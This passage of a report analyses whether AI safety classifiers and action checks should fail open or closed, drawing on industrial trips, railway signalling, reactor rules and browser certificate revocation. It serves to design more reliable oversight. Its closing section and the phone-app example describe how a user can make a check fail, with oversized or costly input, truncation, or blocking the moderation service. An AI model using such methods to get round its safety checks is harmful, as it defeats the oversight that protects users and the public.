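Even for ordinary infrastructure, failing open may work only for a limited time. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces Google's account of a failure that July, in which someone disconnected the wrong switch and cut off part of the system that controls a network. The network failed open as designed and kept carrying traffic. Then its layout changed, its routing information went out of date, and it started losing data. With a safety check, time matters because more attackers are likely to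 notice an outage the longer it lasts, so p may rise. An operator might therefore fail open for the first minute and closed after that.

### Defaults by type of harm and action

An operator can use the formula to choose a default for each kind of request. The table below is a worked example with hypothetical inputs. A refusal counts as one lost minute, and harms are also measured in minutes. The check catches 90% of harmful cases. For text, the model complies with a tenth of harmful requests, as before. For actions, m is 1 because the model has already proposed the action when the check runs. In that case, p is the harmful share of proposed actions.

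| What goes unscreened | Harmful share (p) | Break-even harm | Assumed harm | Cheaper default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: crude insults | 1 in 100 | 1,100 | 10 | Open |
| Text: copied song lyrics | 1 in 1,000 | 11,100 | 100 | Open |
| Text: a phishing e-mail | 1 in 1,000 | 11,100 | 10,000 | Nearly equal |
| Text: encouragement to commit suicide | 1 in 10,000 | 111,000 | 200,000 | Closed, narrowly |
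| Text: help with a mass-casualty weapon | 1 in 1,000,000 | 11.1 million | 200 million | Closed |
| Action: editing a file that has a version history | 1 in 1,000 | 1,110 | 30 | Open |
| Action: drafting an e-mail for the user to review | 1 in 1,000 | 1,110 | 100 | Open |
| Action: sending an e-mail outside the company | 1 in 1,000 | 1,110 | 10,000 | Closed |
| Action: deleting files that have no backup | 1 in 1,000 | 1,110 | 10,000 | Closed |

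The rows for actions are easier to apply. The tool call shows whether the assistant is trying to edit a file or delete it, so the software can choose the default without a classifier. The choice also depends mostly on whether someone can undo the action or stop it in time. For example, the user can reverse a bad edit or decide not to send a bad draft.

If attackers arrived and p in the phishing row rose to one in ten, the break-even harm would fall to about 100 minutes and failing closed would be much less harmful than failing open. The suicide row assumes that one such answer in 100 shortens someone's life by 40 years. Failing open would be less harmful in that row if B were 11 minutes, as in the example of users in crisis. A fixed message with a helpline number could lower B enough to make failing closed less harmful again.

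The weapons row depends on the least certain number. It assumes that one harmful answer in 10,000 leads to an attack that kills 100,000 people, each of whom loses 40 years of life. Failing closed does less harm if the probability is above about one in 190,000. At one in a million, failing open does less harm, and no operator has data that could establish the true probability. The harm from failing closed is much easier to predict. For the hypothetical assistant, users would lose about 500 hours in total to 43 minutes of refusals. An operator has good reason to fail closed if it would rather accept a known loss of that size than risk an unknown and possibly enormous one.

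Choosing a default for each type of text is difficult in practice, because the missing check would have identified the type. If one classifier covers all five types in the table, the operator must use one default for all of them. The expected harm is then about 21 minutes per unscreened request, compared with one minute for a refusal, so the classifier should fail closed. Weapons account for nearly nine-tenths of that harm, although only one harmful request in 12,000 concerns them.

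If separate services handled weapons and suicide and kept working, the harm from the other three types would be 0.92 minutes per request, slightly less than the harm from a refusal. The classifier for those three could then fail open. This requires services that fail separately, unlike Mistral's guardrails in their default setup.

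## What does industrial safety engineering teach about failing safe?

An operator who has chosen a default still has to make sure the system follows it when something breaks. Engineers who protect oil platforms, railways and nuclear reactors first decide which state of the plant keeps people safe, then design the equipment so that the most foreseeable faults lead to that state without anyone having to act.

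### Trips that need no power

A plant that handles dangerous materials usually has a safety system separate from its everyday controls. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), gives the example of a tank whose pressure climbs too high. A sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares it with a limit, and a valve closes. Engineers call this kind of automatic shutdown a trip.

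The controller often closes the valve by switching a signal off. In normal operation, power holds the valve open against a spring, and when the power stops, the spring closes the valve. A cut cable or a power failure therefore has the same effect as a command to close. Engineers call this design de-energize-to-trip. The energy can also come from compressed air or hydraulic pressure, as the safety consultancy Kenexis (2023) points out. Railway air brakes use the same idea. If a train breaks in two, the pipe along it loses pressure and the brakes come on.

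The two program patterns compared earlier differ in the same way. A program that refuses only on an explicit "block" is an energize-to-trip design, because it needs a working check to stop a request. If the program instead continues only on an explicit "allow", a failed check stops every request, as in a de-energize-to-trip design. According to Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety*, many industrial safety functions de-energize to trip because this design behaves more safely when power fails and has fewer dangerous ways to fail.

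Fail-safe design doesn't protect against every fault. Lundteigen defines "fail-safe" as entering the safe state under specific faults, such as a loss of power or of a sensor's signal. A valve that relies on a spring to close it can still stay open if it has rusted in place.

Sensors can also report their own faults. A pressure sensor that detects an internal fault may send zero, or a reading outside its valid range, to mark the measurement as unreliable. An out-of-range value helps only if the receiving program has a separate rule for it. Some Cloudflare customers had no such rule for a bot score of zero.

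### Right-side and wrong-side failures

Railway engineers classify a signaling failure by its effect on protection. *Right side failure* (2023), a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, ERA, defines a right-side failure as one that doesn't reduce the protection that signaling normally provides. A signal stuck on red is a right-side failure, whereas one that shows green while another train occupies the track ahead is a wrong-side failure.

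The distinction matters because people notice a right-side failure when trains stop and passengers complain. After a wrong-side failure, trains may keep running on time, so somebody has to look for the failure. ORR, Britain's rail regulator, wants every wrong-side failure thoroughly investigated, since accidents caused by signaling faults are rare but can be catastrophic. In Australia, ARTC's *Event Notification Quick Reference Guide* calls for the local signaling team to respond immediately to a suspected wrong-side failure, before an engineer has confirmed it.

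An AI service could likewise count right-side and wrong-side failures separately. When a verdict is missing, the failure is right-side if the service blocks the request and wrong-side if it lets the request through. A single "classifier errors" figure combines the two.

Lundteigen describes how a Norwegian signaling system from 1994 avoids showing green by mistake:

1. The operations center asks for a green light. It can only ask, and has no power to overrule the signaling system.
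2. Two safety controllers each decide whether the track ahead is clear and secure.
3. Each controller that agrees must actively power its own set of relays (electrical switches). The lamp turns green only if both do.
4. Each controller reads back the position of its relays and measures the current, to confirm that its command took effect.
5. Either controller can remove the green light by cutting the power. So can a watchdog, a separate device that monitors each controller for faults.

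Without the watchdog, a controller that froze with its output switched on would keep the light green, because de-energizing alone doesn't cover that fault.

Wrong-side failures still happen. *Two trains in the same signal section at South Wingfield* (2023), from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), counts three events with similar causes in six years. Network Rail's *RIDDOR Dangerous Occurrence* (2019) reports trouble with a data changeover in August 2018, while engineers were renewing four level crossings. *Signalling system evolution and historical context* attributes such failures to the people who design, install, test and repair the equipment. RAIB's *Wrong side failures of signalling* (2023) notes that railways increasingly depend on software. RAIB has since begun a preliminary examination of a wrong-side failure near Welshpool on 15 September 2026 in the European Train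 Control System, which replaces trackside lights with in-cab displays.

### What the US requires of reactors

US regulations apply the fail-safe principle to a nuclear reactor's protection system, which detects trouble and starts the response. Criterion 23 of Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50 (eCFR) requires this system to fail into a safe state if it is disconnected, loses its energy supply, or is exposed to conditions such as fire, steam or radiation.

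Criterion 23 also allows failure into "a state demonstrated to be acceptable on some other defined basis", so a designer who chooses such a state has to justify it. Under a similar rule, an AI operator could still let a check for crude insults fail open, and could justify this with a calculation like the one in the previous section. A weapons classifier that failed open because a programmer had set the wrong initial value would break the rule, since nobody would have demonstrated that this was acceptable.

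The neighboring criteria deal with faults that a good failure state can't fix. Criterion 21 requires that no single failure remove the protection and that engineers be able to test the system while the reactor runs. Criterion 22 calls for different technologies in redundant channels where practical, and Criterion 24 requires protection to be sufficiently separate from ordinary control. An assistant that sends both its inputs and its outputs to one classifier service would not meet the single-failure requirement.

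The wording of Criterion 23 may change soon. The US nuclear regulator, NRC (2026), proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor rules in July, but the announcement doesn't mention the criterion. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives a November 2026 deadline for final rules.

### Equipment that must keep running

Some equipment becomes dangerous when it stops. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so cooling has to continue. The same appendix to the US rules requires emergency cooling that can run on either on-site or off-site power alone, even if one component also fails. A reactor's protection system must therefore respond safely to a loss of power, while its cooling system must stay powered.

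Flight controls cannot safely be switched off in the air. Lundteigen describes an aircraft's safe state as continuing to the nearest suitable airport, and a ship's as dropping anchor or continuing to port on reduced engine power. Some chemical plants have to keep running until a reaction finishes, because stopping halfway could let it run out of control. Equipment that keeps working through a fault is called fail-operational.

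Since a spring can't provide this, designers add batteries, stored pressure, a second communication link or a spare controller. If the spare takes over only when the active controller fails, something has to detect the failure, so Lundteigen counts a standby controller as an improvement in uptime but not in safety. Similarly, a second copy of the same AI classifier in another region helps when the first copy crashes, but it never starts if the first copy returns "allow" for everything.

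Energize-to-trip designs can suit safety actions that need power, such as draining a tank or injecting a chemical to slow a reaction. Kenexis also considers them suitable in some plants where false shutdowns do damage. Cloud vendors make a similar argument for failing open, but the industrial designs include backup power because the protection doesn't work without power.

### Failures that nobody notices

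The chance that a safety system is broken when someone needs it depends mostly on dangerous undetected failures, which disable the protection without raising an alarm. According to Lundteigen, self-tests catch 80% to 99% of dangerous failures in controllers, 70% to 90% in sensors and often none in shutdown valves. The rest stay hidden until a scheduled test or a real emergency. An AI example of a hidden failure is an AISIX guardrail that isn't attached to anything.

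IEC 61508, the general international standard for such systems, and IEC 61511, its version for the process industry, measure this risk as the average probability of failure on demand, or PFD. A demand is an event that requires the safety system to act. For one channel (a single chain of sensor, controller and valve) with λ dangerous undetected failures a year and a test every T years, Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, average the probability that the channel has already failed over the time between tests:

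PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt ≈ λT/2

The approximation holds because a failure can begin at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. With λ failures a year, each lasting an average of T/2 years, the channel is out of action for a fraction λT/2 of the time.

Suppose an AI service suffers two silent bypasses a year, in which requests stop reaching the safety check. With monthly tests, λ is 2, T is 1/12, and the PFD is about 0.08. With hourly tests it is about 0.0001. For the hypothetical assistant from earlier, which receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, the intervals compare as follows:

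| Test interval | PFD | Time without the check in a year | Harmful requests unscreened in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.083 | 30 days | About 30,000 |
| Weekly | 0.019 | 7 days | About 7,000 |
| Daily | 0.0027 | 1 day | About 1,000 |
| Hourly | 0.00011 | 1 hour | About 42 |

More frequent tests are often cheaper than a better classifier, and here they cut the unscreened requests by a factor of more than 700. The result rests on several assumptions:

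- Failures occur at random, at a constant average rate.
- λT is small. At monthly intervals the exact answer is 0.079, so the approximation is still close.
- Every test finds every hidden failure, and the repair restores the channel fully.
- Tests and repairs take almost no time, or the plant stops while they last.
- Demands are no more likely to arrive while the channel is broken.

The third assumption often fails. Lundteigen (2007) adds a separate term for failures that a functional test can't reveal, because a test always differs somewhat from a real demand. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) includes "residual" failures for the same reason. If 1% of the assistant's harmful requests arrive in uploaded files and the tests use only typed text, at least 1% go unscreened however often the tests run. Testing hourly instead of daily would barely change the total.

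The standards use PFD for protective functions with at most one demand a year. For busier functions, they count dangerous failures per hour. Safety integrity levels run from 1, the least reliable, to 4. The check with hourly tests has a PFD in the range for level 3, but its failure rate, about 0.00023 an hour, is more than 20 times the limit for level 1. The failure rate is the better measure for this assistant, because a harmful request arrives about every 86 seconds and an hourly test can't find the bypass in time.

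### One channel, two or three

Plants often install several channels and set a voting rule. In one-out-of-two voting, either channel can trip the plant. Two-out-of-two voting requires both to agree, and two-out-of-three requires any two.

The table uses Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas and their example rate of one dangerous undetected failure per million hours, with yearly tests. The third column assumes that 10% of failures are common-cause failures, which disable all the channels together, as a design error or a flood might. The last column is a separate illustration that assumes each channel raises one false alarm a year and takes a day to fix.

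| Rule for tripping | PFD, independent channels | PFD, 10% common-cause failures | Spurious trips, independent channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 1 a year |
| One out of two | 0.000026 | 0.00046 | 2 a year |
| Two out of two | 0.0088 | 0.0083 | 1 in 180 years |
| Two out of three | 0.000077 | 0.00050 | 1 in 60 years |

One-out-of-two voting is best at catching danger but causes twice as many spurious trips as a single channel. Two-out-of-two voting nearly eliminates spurious trips but misses danger twice as often as a single channel. Two-out-of-three voting does well on both counts, which explains much of its appeal despite the cost of a third channel.

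Common-cause failures remove most of the gain from redundancy. In the two-out-of-three case, they account for about 87% of the probability of failure on demand (PFD), so a fourth identical channel would help very little. If 10% of false alarms also had a common cause, spurious trips would rise from one every 60 years to about one every nine years.

Engineers reduce this problem by making the channels different. An older requirement for railway controllers was that separate teams write each controller's software, sharing only the specification. According to Lundteigen, a more common method now is to run the same program on both controllers and invert the outputs of one. That should expose some hardware faults, but an error in the shared program would still affect both. Testing the channels at different times also helps, because the first test can reveal a fault they share.

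If the system detects that one of three channels has failed, it can switch to one-out-of-two voting on the other two and stay protected during the repair.

### Why people switch protection off

A spurious shutdown interrupts production, and restarting takes work. NTNU course notes define it as a shutdown that happens without the condition the system is meant to respond to. If a plant averages two of these a year and one real emergency every ten years, a crew that works there for three years can expect six spurious shutdowns and has a 74% chance of never seeing a real emergency. That experience can lead the crew to see the safety system as the problem.

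Operators also have legitimate reasons to bypass protection. To test a pressure sensor without stopping the plant, technicians isolate it from the process while the control room inhibits the shutdown signal. They raise the pressure in the sensor's tubing to the limit and confirm that the controller reads it correctly. If nobody removes the inhibit afterward, the plant keeps running without that protection, even though the sensor passed its test.

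Even short bypasses can account for most of the risk. If operators bypass the single channel in the table for 5% of the year, or 18 days, its PFD rises from 0.0044 to about 0.054. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate a similar effect for a pair of channels when one takes a month to repair. Disconnecting both during the repair contributes 57 times as much to the PFD as all the hidden failures. Leaving the healthy channel connected avoids nearly all of that contribution.

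A safety system that trips less often may protect people better because operators will leave it on, even if it looks slightly worse on paper. Lundteigen warns that a higher integrity level doesn't always mean more safety, partly because systems with higher levels can be hard to maintain and may stop production more often.

IEC 61508 requires continuous monitoring of every temporary bypass. Operators must keep the bypass within a time limit and take other precautions while it lasts. Norway's offshore regulator requires staff to know which protections are out of service. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, when a self-test finds a fault, the operator must either keep running with substitute precautions during the repair or shut down.

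Operators of AI services face the same temptation. If an operator sets a slow check to fail open just to stop the errors, they have installed a bypass with no time limit and no substitute precaution.

### What carries over to AI services

A heartbeat is the software counterpart of the railway watchdog. The safety check sends a short message every few seconds, and if the messages stop, the gateway treats the check as down. It can then apply the chosen default without making every request wait for a timeout. But a heartbeat shows only that the check is running. The AISIX guardrail that was attached to nothing could still send heartbeats. To detect that fault, an operator has to send a harmless test request that the check should block, much as the railway controllers read back their relays.

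Like a green light, default-deny wiring requires a positive signal before anything proceeds. The software that sends e-mail could demand a signed approval for each message, valid for a few seconds, which only the action check can issue. If the check crashed, or a programmer forgot to call it on a new code path, the sender would have no approval and the e-mail would not go out. This is more reliable than depending on an instruction in the calling program to run the check, which a programmer could accidentally omit from a new code path. The approval has to cover the exact message, or software could change the recipient after the check had passed it.

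Managed bypasses are the easiest practice to copy and need no new technology. An operator who has to disable a check can record who disabled it and why, set a time for it to come back on automatically, and keep an alarm visible until then. Meanwhile, the substitute precaution might be to make users approve each e-mail themselves.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The PFD formula assumes that demands occur independently of channel failures. High pressure in a tank is no more likely when the sensor is broken, but a person who discovers that a classifier is down can send a thousand harmful requests before anyone repairs it. The chance that each of those requests meets a broken check is close to one, whatever the yearly average. Attackers may also cause the failure themselves.

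A safe state is also harder to define for an assistant than for a valve that stops the flow by closing. An assistant's silence can harm someone in crisis, as the previous section described. If an agent's action check fails while the agent is moving customer records between two databases, stopping could leave some records in neither. Where no state is safe in every situation, Lundteigen advises choosing the one that suits the most critical operating mode. An agent's critical mode can change from one action to the next, so its operator would need to apply that advice to each kind of action separately.

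Voting among classifiers may also help less than it appears to. Suppose three classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail to return a verdict 2% of the time, with all these failures independent, and a request needs two "allow" verdicts to proceed. When all three return verdicts, only 2.8% of harmful requests get through. Missing verdicts alone would stop just 0.12% of requests, compared with 2% for a single classifier that fails closed. But classifiers trained on similar data are likely to miss the same disguised prompts. If half of each classifier's misses are shared by all three, about 5.8% of harmful requests get through. Buying from three vendors may not help much if their classifiers are built on the same base model, and an outage at a shared cloud provider could remove all three verdicts at once.

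The largest gap is in failure data. Plant operators record failures, recalculate the rates and revise their test intervals over a system's life of 15 to 30 years. The rate of two silent bypasses a year in the example above is an assumption, and the vendor documentation described earlier gives no such rate. An operator also can't infer a low rate from one year with no detected bypasses. Even if bypasses happened three times a year on average, about one year in 20 would have none, and a year in which nobody tested for them would also show none.

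A constant failure rate may be the wrong model for software checks. Valves wear out, but software checks mostly stop working because someone changed something, as when Cloudflare's engineers changed a database permission and Google's introduced a policy containing blank fields. The safety standards classify such mistakes as systematic errors and try to prevent them by regulating how engineers work. An AI operator who tests only on a schedule won't find such a fault until the next test. Testing after every change to the classifier, the gateway or their settings can reveal many of these faults within minutes. A test run when Google's faulty code was first released would still have missed the problem, because that code stayed idle until the policy changed two weeks later.

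## What did soft-fail certificate checking show?

For years, web browsers queried a remote service to check whether a website's certificate was still valid. This check failed open, and the attackers it was meant to stop could usually make it fail. Engineers argued about whether it should fail open or closed, but Firefox made the most progress by storing the results in the browser, which removed the need for the query.

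### How a browser learns about a stolen key

A certificate is a statement, signed by an organization called a certificate authority, that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. The browser checks the site's certificate each time it opens a secure connection. If someone steals the site's private key, the thief can pose as the site until the certificate expires. The owner can ask the authority to revoke the certificate early, but browsers then need a way to learn that it has been revoked.

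A certificate authority can publish a certificate revocation list (CRL), which contains the serial numbers of all the certificates it has revoked. Chung, Lok and colleagues report in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* that these lists can be as large as 76 MB, which is a lot to download before opening one page. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser ask about a single certificate instead. The authority's server, called a responder, returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Browsers can store the reply and reuse it until it expires, typically after a few days.

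A browser that gets no reply has no verdict on the certificate. If it accepts the certificate anyway, it soft-fails, which is the web's term for failing open. If it rejects the certificate, it hard-fails, or fails closed.

### Langley's argument

Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, described a test of soft-fail in *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. He sent several browsers' traffic through a program that let secure connections pass but answered every revocation query with a server error. Internet Explorer and Safari opened the test site without warning. Firefox only removed a mark it gave specially vetted sites. Chrome on Windows showed a small notice, which Langley expected many people to ignore.

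He explained why this matters in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) and again in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014):

1. To use a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept traffic between the visitor and the website.
2. Most attackers who can do this are close to the visitor. They may run a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, for example, or control the cables into a country.
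3. The visitor's revocation query travels over the same connection, so the attacker can block it too.
4. The browser gets no reply, soft-fails and accepts the revoked certificate.

Langley compared soft-fail certificate checking to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because it may work 99% of the time but only when nobody needs it. The check might return no verdict for 1% of ordinary visits and 100% of attacks, in which case every attack succeeds, however accurate the check is otherwise.

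Some attackers are close to the website instead and may hijack the records that tell browsers where to find it. They usually can't block the visitor's revocation check. In 2011, Langley accepted that revocation works against these attackers, but by 2014 he had described two ways around it. The attacker can save a "good" reply from before the revocation and send it with the certificate, and that reply will probably stay valid until the hijacking ends. An attacker who controls the site can also pass an authority's ownership test to get a new certificate, then go to another authority if the first one revokes it.

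### Where soft-fail still helps

Langley's argument depends on the attacker controlling the victim's network, and he made an exception for signed software. An attacker can e-mail someone a malicious program without controlling their network, but would need that control to stop the victim's computer from checking whether the program's certificate is still valid. A soft-fail check therefore makes this attack much harder.

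GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* rightly objects that not all attackers of websites are well placed either, but few of them fall outside Langley's cases. To fall outside them, an attacker would have to intercept the site's traffic but be unable to block the revocation query, have no unexpired "good" reply and be unable to obtain a new certificate.

GRC also argued that a browser might download a full revocation list on a safe network and be protected by it later. Langley replied in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) that browsers preferred OCSP, which covers one certificate at a time. The Windows software that many browsers used downloaded a list only after it had stored 50 OCSP replies from the same authority. Authorities also split their lists to save bandwidth, so the downloaded part might not cover the site being visited. Langley said GRC's point was an argument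 for sending lists to browsers in advance.

The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes. If an authority revokes a certificate that it issued in error and the website keeps using it, nobody is blocking the query, so a soft-fail check will warn visitors.

### Why browsers didn't hard-fail

Hard-fail would have stopped the attacker at the fourth step, but every website would then have depended on its certificate authority's responder. Langley imagined a six-hour outage at a large authority making much of the secure web unreachable. He also expected attackers to flood responders with traffic, since disabling one would take down many sites, and he doubted that authorities could afford the defenses. Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* makes the same point about outages.

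Hotel and airport Wi-Fi caused another problem. These networks often block everything except a login page until the visitor signs in. They also block the query that checks whether the login page's certificate has been revoked, so a hard-fail browser would not open the page the visitor needs to get online.

Live queries were also slow, though measurements of how slow differ widely:

- Langley gave a median of about 300 ms for successful queries in 2012, with a mean of nearly a second.
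- Zhu, Amann and Heidemann, in *Measuring the Latency and Pervasiveness of TLS Certificate Revocation*, recorded about 42 million queries at the University of California, Berkeley, over 56 days in 2015. The median was about 20 ms, largely because networks of servers close to users answered 94% of queries. Fewer than 0.1% took between five seconds and eight minutes.
- Mozilla's *CRLite* (2020) reports data from people using a test version of Firefox between 11 December 2019 and 6 January 2020. There, 9.9% of queries reached the one-second time limit, so these users waited a full second and got no verdict.

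Berkeley's fast connection may explain part of the gap. If Firefox had hard-failed with the same time limit, about one query in ten would have ended in an error page.

OCSP queries also reveal to the certificate authority which site someone at a particular internet address is about to visit. Most queries are unencrypted, so anyone else on the route can usually read them too. Slowness and poor privacy are objections to live queries in general, since soft-fail and hard-fail browsers send the same queries.

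### How often responders failed

From 25 April to 4 September 2018, Chung and colleagues sent hourly queries about 14,634 certificates to 536 responders, using rented servers in Oregon, Virginia, São Paulo, Paris, Sydney and Seoul. More than a third of the responders had at least one outage visible from at least one location. These outages usually lasted a couple of hours.

The average failure rate is less clear. The paper gives 1.7% overall, but its averages by location range from 2.2% in Virginia to 5.7% in São Paulo. The overall average can't be lower than every location's average if they cover the same queries, so the data probably don't support an estimate more precise than a few percent.

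Failures came in clusters. On 25 April, a responder belonging to Comodo, a large certificate authority, stopped answering three of the six locations for two hours. Another 14 responders also failed because they were other names for the same service or shared its address. About 163,000 popular websites lost their revocation check in those locations. Under hard-fail, visitors without a stored reply could not have opened those sites.

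Some responders returned a success code but no usable content. Eight of them persistently sent empty replies, the single character "0" or a web page's program code. One authority's responder returned "unknown" for all 5,375 certificates tested from the authority's own revocation list, so a browser that treated "unknown" as "not revoked" would have accepted all of them.

The busiest responders may have done better. Chung and colleagues also examined about 60 hours of logs from Akamai, a company that stores and delivers web content for others. Akamai's servers contacted about 20 responders in that time, and every attempt returned a success code.

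### Must-Staple

A website can fetch the OCSP reply about its own certificate and send it to each visitor, a method called stapling. The visitor's browser then doesn't need to contact the authority, which removes the delay, the privacy leak and the trouble with hotel Wi-Fi. But an attacker can leave the reply out, and a soft-fail browser will connect without it.

OCSP Must-Staple closes that gap with a mark in the certificate telling the browser to reject the connection if no valid reply comes with it. The browser hard-fails only for websites that have asked for this. A short responder outage does no harm if the website fetches replies early, because replies typically stay valid for about a week. An attacker can still staple an old "good" reply until it expires.

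In April 2018, Chung and colleagues found the Must-Staple mark on only 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates. They also tested browsers on a website that had a Must-Staple certificate but had stapling turned off. Of 16 combinations of browser and operating system, only the four running Firefox on desktop computers or Android rejected the connection. The other 12 accepted the certificate without sending their own query to check whether it had been revoked.

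Web server software also handled Must-Staple badly. Nginx, a popular web server, sent no stapled reply to the first visitor after it started, so a browser that obeyed Must-Staple would refuse to load the site for that visitor. Apache, its main rival, deleted a stored reply that was still valid if it couldn't reach the responder for a new one. A brief responder outage could therefore take a Must-Staple website offline. Cloudflare's fail-stale policy avoids this mistake.

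In a post about the end of OCSP, Helme recalls that website owners didn't want their sites' availability to depend on a responder they didn't control. Chrome's developers also declined to support Must-Staple. In the mailing-list discussion *Feature request*, one participant explains that the project's experience and user data showed it wasn't ready.

### The Mac outage of 12 November 2020

macOS uses OCSP for signed software, where soft-fail makes sense. When someone opens an app, macOS may check with Apple's responder whether the developer's certificate is still valid. If the computer is offline, macOS skips the check and opens the app.

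On 12 November 2020, apps on many Macs hung when opened. Jannone (2020), in *Does Apple really log every app you run?*, explains that Apple's responder was still reachable but extremely slow, so macOS kept waiting for a reply instead of skipping the check. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), a collection of reports from the day, records that the developer Jeff Johnson traced the fault and found that either disconnecting from the internet or blocking the responder's address fixed it.

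The check failed open when the responder was unreachable but, in effect, failed closed when it was slow. A short timeout would have made it fail open in both cases. An operator of an AI assistant can make the same mistake by handling refused connections but setting no timeout, and a test that just switches the classifier off wouldn't reveal the problem.

The outage also led people to bypass the protection. Users shared instructions for blocking the responder permanently, and others warned that this would stop Macs from detecting revoked certificates. Apple blamed two faulty settings: a server setting that kept Macs from storing replies and a setting in its content delivery network. Johnson found that Macs had begun storing replies for half a day instead of five minutes. This makes outages less disruptive, but a Mac may take longer to detect a revocation.

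The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) suggests that live checks could block malicious software within minutes, whereas macOS had earlier relied on a local list of revoked certificates that Apple updated at most once every couple of weeks. Johnson disputes that the list covered these certificates. Apple promised stronger protection against server failures and a setting to turn the checks off, but the setting still hadn't appeared a year later.

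### Removing the live query

Chrome's developers decided in 2012 to stop making most live queries and instead send browsers a list of important revocations, called a CRLSet, through Chrome's update system. An attacker can defeat this only by blocking updates continuously from the moment of the revocation, not just during the attack. But CRLSets omit most revocations. Langley estimated in 2014 that a full list would take 39 MB and might reach 300 MB within five years, which seemed too much to send to every user. According to Mozilla's 2025 post *CRLite*, Chrome's recent lists include about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%.

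Firefox's system, CRLite, covers all revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs. It compresses them with filters, which are compact data structures for testing whether an item is in a set. A small filter sometimes wrongly identifies a valid certificate as revoked. Because the logs list the valid certificates too, Mozilla can find these errors in advance and correct them with a second filter. Firefox downloads an average of 300 kB a day and updates its copy every 12 hours.

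Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and planned to stop OCSP queries for ordinary certificates in version 142. As CRLite's share of checks rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 ms. Mozilla has also prepared a release of CRLite for Firefox on Android.

Short-lived certificates make revocation less necessary. Langley proposed in 2011 that certificates last only a few days, so that an authority could "revoke" one by not renewing it. If someone steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life, the certificate has on average half its life left. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate, the longest allowed when Mozilla described CRLite, and three days for a six-day one. According to a reply in the forum thread *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, the maximum will fall to 47 days by 2029, and six-day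 certificates will be optional.

| Method | If the authority's service is down for six hours | How long a revoked certificate can still fool a browser |
|---|---|---|
| OCSP with soft-fail | Sites open unchecked | For as long as the attacker blocks queries |
| OCSP with hard-fail | Sites without a stored reply don't open | Until the last "good" reply expires, usually days |
| Must-Staple | No effect if the website fetched its reply early | Until the last "good" reply expires, usually days |
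| CRLSet | No effect on stored data | About a day if the list includes it, otherwise until it expires |
| CRLite | No effect on stored data | About 12 hours after Mozilla publishes the revocation |
| Short-lived certificate | No effect unless a renewal is due | Until it expires, within days |

Local data can still be missing or out of date. In Mozilla's early trial, some certificates were too new for the stored filter, and some browsers had failed to download the filter or had a copy too old to use. But an outage of the update service does no immediate harm, so engineers have hours to fix it.

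OCSP is disappearing. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, switched off its responder on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason and the cost of running the service as another. At its peak earlier that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. The industry's rules had made OCSP optional in 2023 (Let's Encrypt, *Intent to End OCSP Service*). Google's certificate authority set a later date of 1 May 2026 for customers who needed more time (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

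### Could an AI check work without a live query?

CRLite works because Mozilla can use public logs to list nearly every certificate a browser might check in advance, and each certificate's status is the same for everyone and rarely changes. An AI classifier has to judge text that nobody has written before. Even if every prompt had 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible prompts, far too many to judge ahead of time.

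Operators can screen repeated content once and store the verdict. If an assistant reads the same company handbook in every conversation, the operator can store the verdict with a digital fingerprint of the file, so that any change requires a new check. The stored verdict doesn't cover harm that comes from combining the handbook with a particular request. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier was harder to evade when it checked prompts and answers together, which suggests that separate checks can miss something.

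Actions are often easier to check during an outage. In the invoice example, the software could check the address against a local list of approved recipients that includes the accountant. It would still need a classifier to detect someone's bank password in the summary.

Instead of distributing verdicts in advance, an operator can run a copy of the classifier on the same machine as the model. This removes the network call and the dependence on an outside vendor, and a smaller local copy can serve as a backup. But the copy still has to examine each new prompt, so it can fail to return a verdict. Certificate checking reduced this risk further, because looking up a stored answer takes almost no computation.

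Short-lived permissions carry over more directly. Suppose a monitoring service lets an agent send e-mail for an hour at a time and renews the permission every five minutes. An outage of less than 55 minutes has no effect, and a longer one stops the agent's e-mail automatically. But if the operator wants to stop a misbehaving agent during an outage, the agent might keep its permission for up to an hour. The permission also doesn't show that any particular e-mail is safe, so the action check still has to read each one.

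Langley's argument applies fully only when the attacker controls the connection to the check. A phone app that calls a moderation service directly and fails open has the same weakness as the browser, because its user can block the service's address and keep using the model. Most hosted assistants call their checks from the operator's own servers, where a user can't cut the connection. A soft-fail check is more useful there, unless the user can overload it or write a prompt that makes it fail.

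## Can someone make a safety check fail on purpose?

A user may be able to make a safety check fail without cutting its connection to the assistant, by sending input the check can't handle. The input may be longer than the check accepts, or it may take so much time or memory that the check returns no verdict. Surrounding software may also shorten the input for the check but not for the model, so that the model receives text that was never checked. Accidental faults affect requests more or less at random, but an attacker can cause these failures specifically on harmful requests.

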